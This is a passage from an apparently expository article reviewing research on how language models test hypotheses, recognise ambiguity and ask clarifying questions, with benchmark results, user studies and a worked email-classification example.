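| Set-ups | Ordinary prompt | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning | 42 | 55 | 57 |
| Five without reasoning | 19 | 25 | 13 |

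Fewer positive tests can't fully explain success. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B found the rule more often with reasoning (41% of games) than without it (33%), even though reasoning cut its negative tests from 0.50 to 0.14 per positive test. The measure of success is also generous, because it counts a model that stated the right rule on turn 10 and then abandoned it.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers in Wason's game with everyday categories, because the original game is probably in models' training data. The model playing the game sees three items and must work out their category. For example, it might see a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsier, where the category is "animal". On each of its 20 turns, it can either propose three more items and state the rule it is testing, or guess the category. A second copy of the same model reports whether all three proposed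 items belong.

Twelve models played 100 games each. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, won 75%, and the best model without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%. Models that relied more on positive tests won less often (rank correlation −0.78). Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66 to 82% for the models without reasoning.

The researchers had another model, GPT-5-Mini, compare the player's stated rule with the hidden one at every test. For every model except GPT-5.2-Chat, the rule was too narrow in more than half of the tests, so positive tests could not refute it. GPT-5.2-Chat's rules more often overlapped with the hidden category, including some members and missing others.

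The game's design made narrow rules likely because the examples came from a small part of the hidden category. If the category is "animal" and all three examples are owls, the size principle strongly favours "owls". That first guess is reasonable, but it is wrong because the examples are not a random sample. People can easily create the same problem by choosing three similar examples.

The correlation across models doesn't prove that negative testing causes success, because stronger models may be better at everything. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore analysed the 1,200 individual games while allowing for differences between models. For a typical model, their equation predicts a success rate of about 88% with no positive tests and 10% with only positive tests. This gap could still partly reflect easier games. Jhaveri and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They changed the prompt but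 kept the games the same, and the reasoning models improved.

Better tests also can't make up for poor proposals. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it proposed at least one rule about the words themselves, such as their spelling. Most models won fewer than a third of games where the category was "artifact", probably because guitars, churches and missiles have so little in common. Some of the stronger models reached the right category but then dropped it or ran out of turns before guessing.

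### Listing the possible meanings

In these games the player can get a truthful answer about any case, but a system that helps a person must decide whether to interrupt them with a question. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested models on 575 ambiguous and 425 unambiguous questions, and found that they recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it.

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave four models planning problems in which a simulated user had goals that the request left out. None of the models asked a question unprompted, though this is weak evidence that they are reluctant to ask, because the prompt told them to name the user's goals. Guessing without asking questions, Qwen3.5-27B named 44 to 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the type of problem, and got the whole set exactly right in only 15 to 56% of cases. Prompting models to ask questions first greatly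 improved the results on some types of problem.

A system can also avoid the extra exchange by giving several answers at once. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small model to list the possible meanings of a request, with an answer for each. For example, in the request "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget may apply to both kinds of film or only to thrillers. The model should state both meanings and write a database query for each.

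The training data contained the valid answers but not the interpretations of the request behind them. For an ambiguous request, the model's reward was the share of valid answers it found. For an unambiguous request, the reward was the share of the model's own answers that were valid, which discouraged needless alternatives. The table shows the percentage of ambiguous requests for which each system found every valid answer.

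| Requests | Small model, prompted | Much larger model, prompted | Small model, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 3.8 | 18.3 | 74.1 |
| Queries from a collection not used in training | 9.3 | 38.2 | 49.1 |
| Questions in a conversation | 45.5 | 45.5 | 61.0 |

The training works, and taking separate samples from the model did not recover the missing meanings. But the trained model often lists too much. On conversational questions with only one meaning, just 41% of its answers were valid. The ambiguous requests had just over two valid answers on average, which made them fairly easy to cover, whereas a handful of examples can fit far more rules than that.

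Three annotators checked 172 of the stated meanings and judged that about 90% matched the answers beside them. A person choosing from the list relies on these meanings, but the study didn't test whether people choose the right item or notice when none is right. The model also sometimes stated a meaning correctly but wrote a query that did something else, an error the person could easily miss.

Saparina and Lapata also compared their model with a system that asks clarifying questions. Their model's answers were closer to the correct ones, scoring 83.0 against 75.1 on a measure of similarity in meaning. The two systems used different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't establish that listing meanings is better than asking.

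### When people answer the questions

A question can be informative and still not worth asking. Two rules might disagree only about cases that will never come up, so that settling the matter gains a full bit but changes nothing. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, therefore define a question's value by its effect on the outcome:

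value = expected quality of the best result after the answer − expected quality of the best result now

In one example, someone requests a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask about the food or the wood of the table. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more.

To train an assistant on this idea, they took very detailed descriptions of photographs, removed 1 to 15 details, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, could question a simulated user who knew the full description, and its reward was the share of missing details it recovered. With one question per missing detail, training raised recovery from 28% to 78%. When the assistant couldn't ask anything, it recovered about 14% with or without training, so the improvement came from the questions and not from better guesses. Letting the assistant decide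 when to stop asking lowered recovery by 7 to 13 percentage points.

They then ran a preregistered study with 76 people. In each of six rounds, a participant saw a picture, wrote a request for a copy of it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. Half the rounds used the trained assistant and half the untrained one.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
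| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the whole exchange | 195 | 267 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in similarity to the picture | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained assistant got better results from fewer answers, partly because it asked longer questions and fewer yes-or-no questions. A yes-or-no answer provides at most 1 bit of information, while an open answer can provide much more. The gain in similarity is small in absolute terms (identical pictures would score 1), and nobody measured whether participants were happier with the result. Participants could look at the target picture throughout, so they always knew what they wanted.

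Answering clarifying questions can make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Half of them answered two clarifying questions before seeing the assistant's recommendation, and the other half saw it straight away. In two of the three decisions, the recommendation broke one of the stated requirements. For example, it might offer the professional installation the participant preferred, but too late for the one-week deadline.

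People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations, asked for fewer changes and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including wrong ones. Their general trust in the assistant didn't change. They were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered.

The recommendations given after questions also followed the participant's stated preferences, so participants may have accepted more of them partly because they were more suitable. The study can't separate this from the effect of being asked. The practical risk is the same either way, because an assistant that asks good questions will normally give more suitable answers too. The errors were also hard to spot. In a pilot with 21 people, only six noticed a broken requirement and only one noticed a factual error.

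### Words, cases and open questions

Suppose a manager has sorted some emails into "urgent" and "not urgent", and two rules fit: "mentions a deadline" and "comes from an angry customer". A system could show the manager both rules and ask which is right. It could show a polite email with a deadline and an angry one without, and ask whether each is urgent. Or it could ask what makes an email urgent. None of the studies above compares all three, but each approach has predictable weaknesses.

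Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let Me Clarify* that people sometimes discover what they mean only when they see their description applied. They asked 62 people about 50 descriptions of school essays, from precise ones to vague ones such as "the ideas should be well argued". Descriptions that people rated as vaguer also drew a wider range of interpretations from other participants (correlation 0.73).

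Participants also read prepared dialogues in which someone clarified a description. Steady clarification lowered the vagueness rating by 1.94 points on a five-point scale. In dialogues where the speaker later contradicted an earlier statement, the rating fell from 3.02 to 2.00 and then rose to 3.53, so further answers can leave the meaning less clear than before. These ratings came from readers, not from the people whose intentions were in question, so they don't show how often people change their minds.

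For an undecided manager, showing the two rules in words is risky, because it suggests that one of them must be right. Showing the two emails is more useful, since it makes the manager consider a difference they may never have thought about. But the reply may be a decision made on the spot. If a later answer contradicts it, the usual scoring methods will count one answer as a mistake, even though the manager may have changed their mind. The system should allow "I'm not sure" as an answer, and ask again about the cases that matter most. An open question lets the manager think aloud, though the reply may be no more precise than "things that can't wait".

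Holter and colleagues' own system mixes these approaches. It asks open questions to bring up new ideas and narrower ones to choose between readings, then shows how a proposed measure would score real texts. To decide whether a description needs clarifying, it has a language model write ten readings and measures how much they differ. The amount of difference correlated with people's vagueness ratings at 0.74. However, if the model can generate only one reading, the system will treat the description as clear even if it is ambiguous.

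Cases are the safest choice when the manager might misread a rule. The manager might take "mentions a deadline" to include "as soon as possible", while the program that applies the rule looks only for dates. They could then approve the rule without anyone noticing the difference. Asking them to label an email that says "as soon as possible" would reveal it. Cases can also mislead if they differ in more than one way. The manager may mark the polite email as urgent because it reports a broken server, and the system would wrongly attribute the label to the deadline. Using a pair of emails that are identical except for the deadline avoids this. With an open question, the system may misread the manager instead, because it has to interpret the reply.

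The manager may also accept a wrong rule because it sounds plausible. Suppose people approve the right rule 95% of the time, but also approve a plausible wrong one 60% of the time. An approval raises the odds that the rule is right by a factor of only 1.6. If the two rules disagree about an email, and people label it correctly 95% of the time, their label changes the odds by a factor of 19. Starting from even odds, showing the rule provides an expected 0.14 bits of information, and showing the email provides 0.71 bits. These percentages are invented, but showing the rule is less informative whenever people approve wrong rules much more often than they mislabel cases. Showing competing rules side by side should help, because the manager then has to compare them.

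Asking about rules in words and asking about example cases both depend on the system's list of candidate rules. If the manager meant "reports something that stops people working", neither listed rule is right, and the two emails may not show this. An open question can reveal the missing rule, but it can't be relied on alone, because people often describe their rules vaguely, as participants did in the "wudsy" experiment.

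The three approaches therefore work best together, in sequence. An open question should come first, before the system's suggestions influence the manager, and the reply can go into the prompt for new candidate rules. Labelling cases on which the candidates disagree can then narrow the list. Finally, the system should show the leading rule in words, with some emails that it includes and some that it excludes, chosen partly from those on which every candidate agreed. The results of Zheng and colleagues suggest that people will be less alert by this stage, so it is better to have the manager label these emails before seeing how the rule classifies them.

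The effort people are willing to make limits how many questions a system can ask. In the study by M R and colleagues, participants answered a median of three questions per round. Three yes-or-no answers can separate at most eight rules, even if every question splits the remaining rules in half and every answer is correct. Finding good questions also takes work. A computer can search thousands of inputs for a disagreement when the rules are programs. But if a language model has to judge each email, and two rules disagree on only 2% of them, it must read about 50 emails to find one good question.
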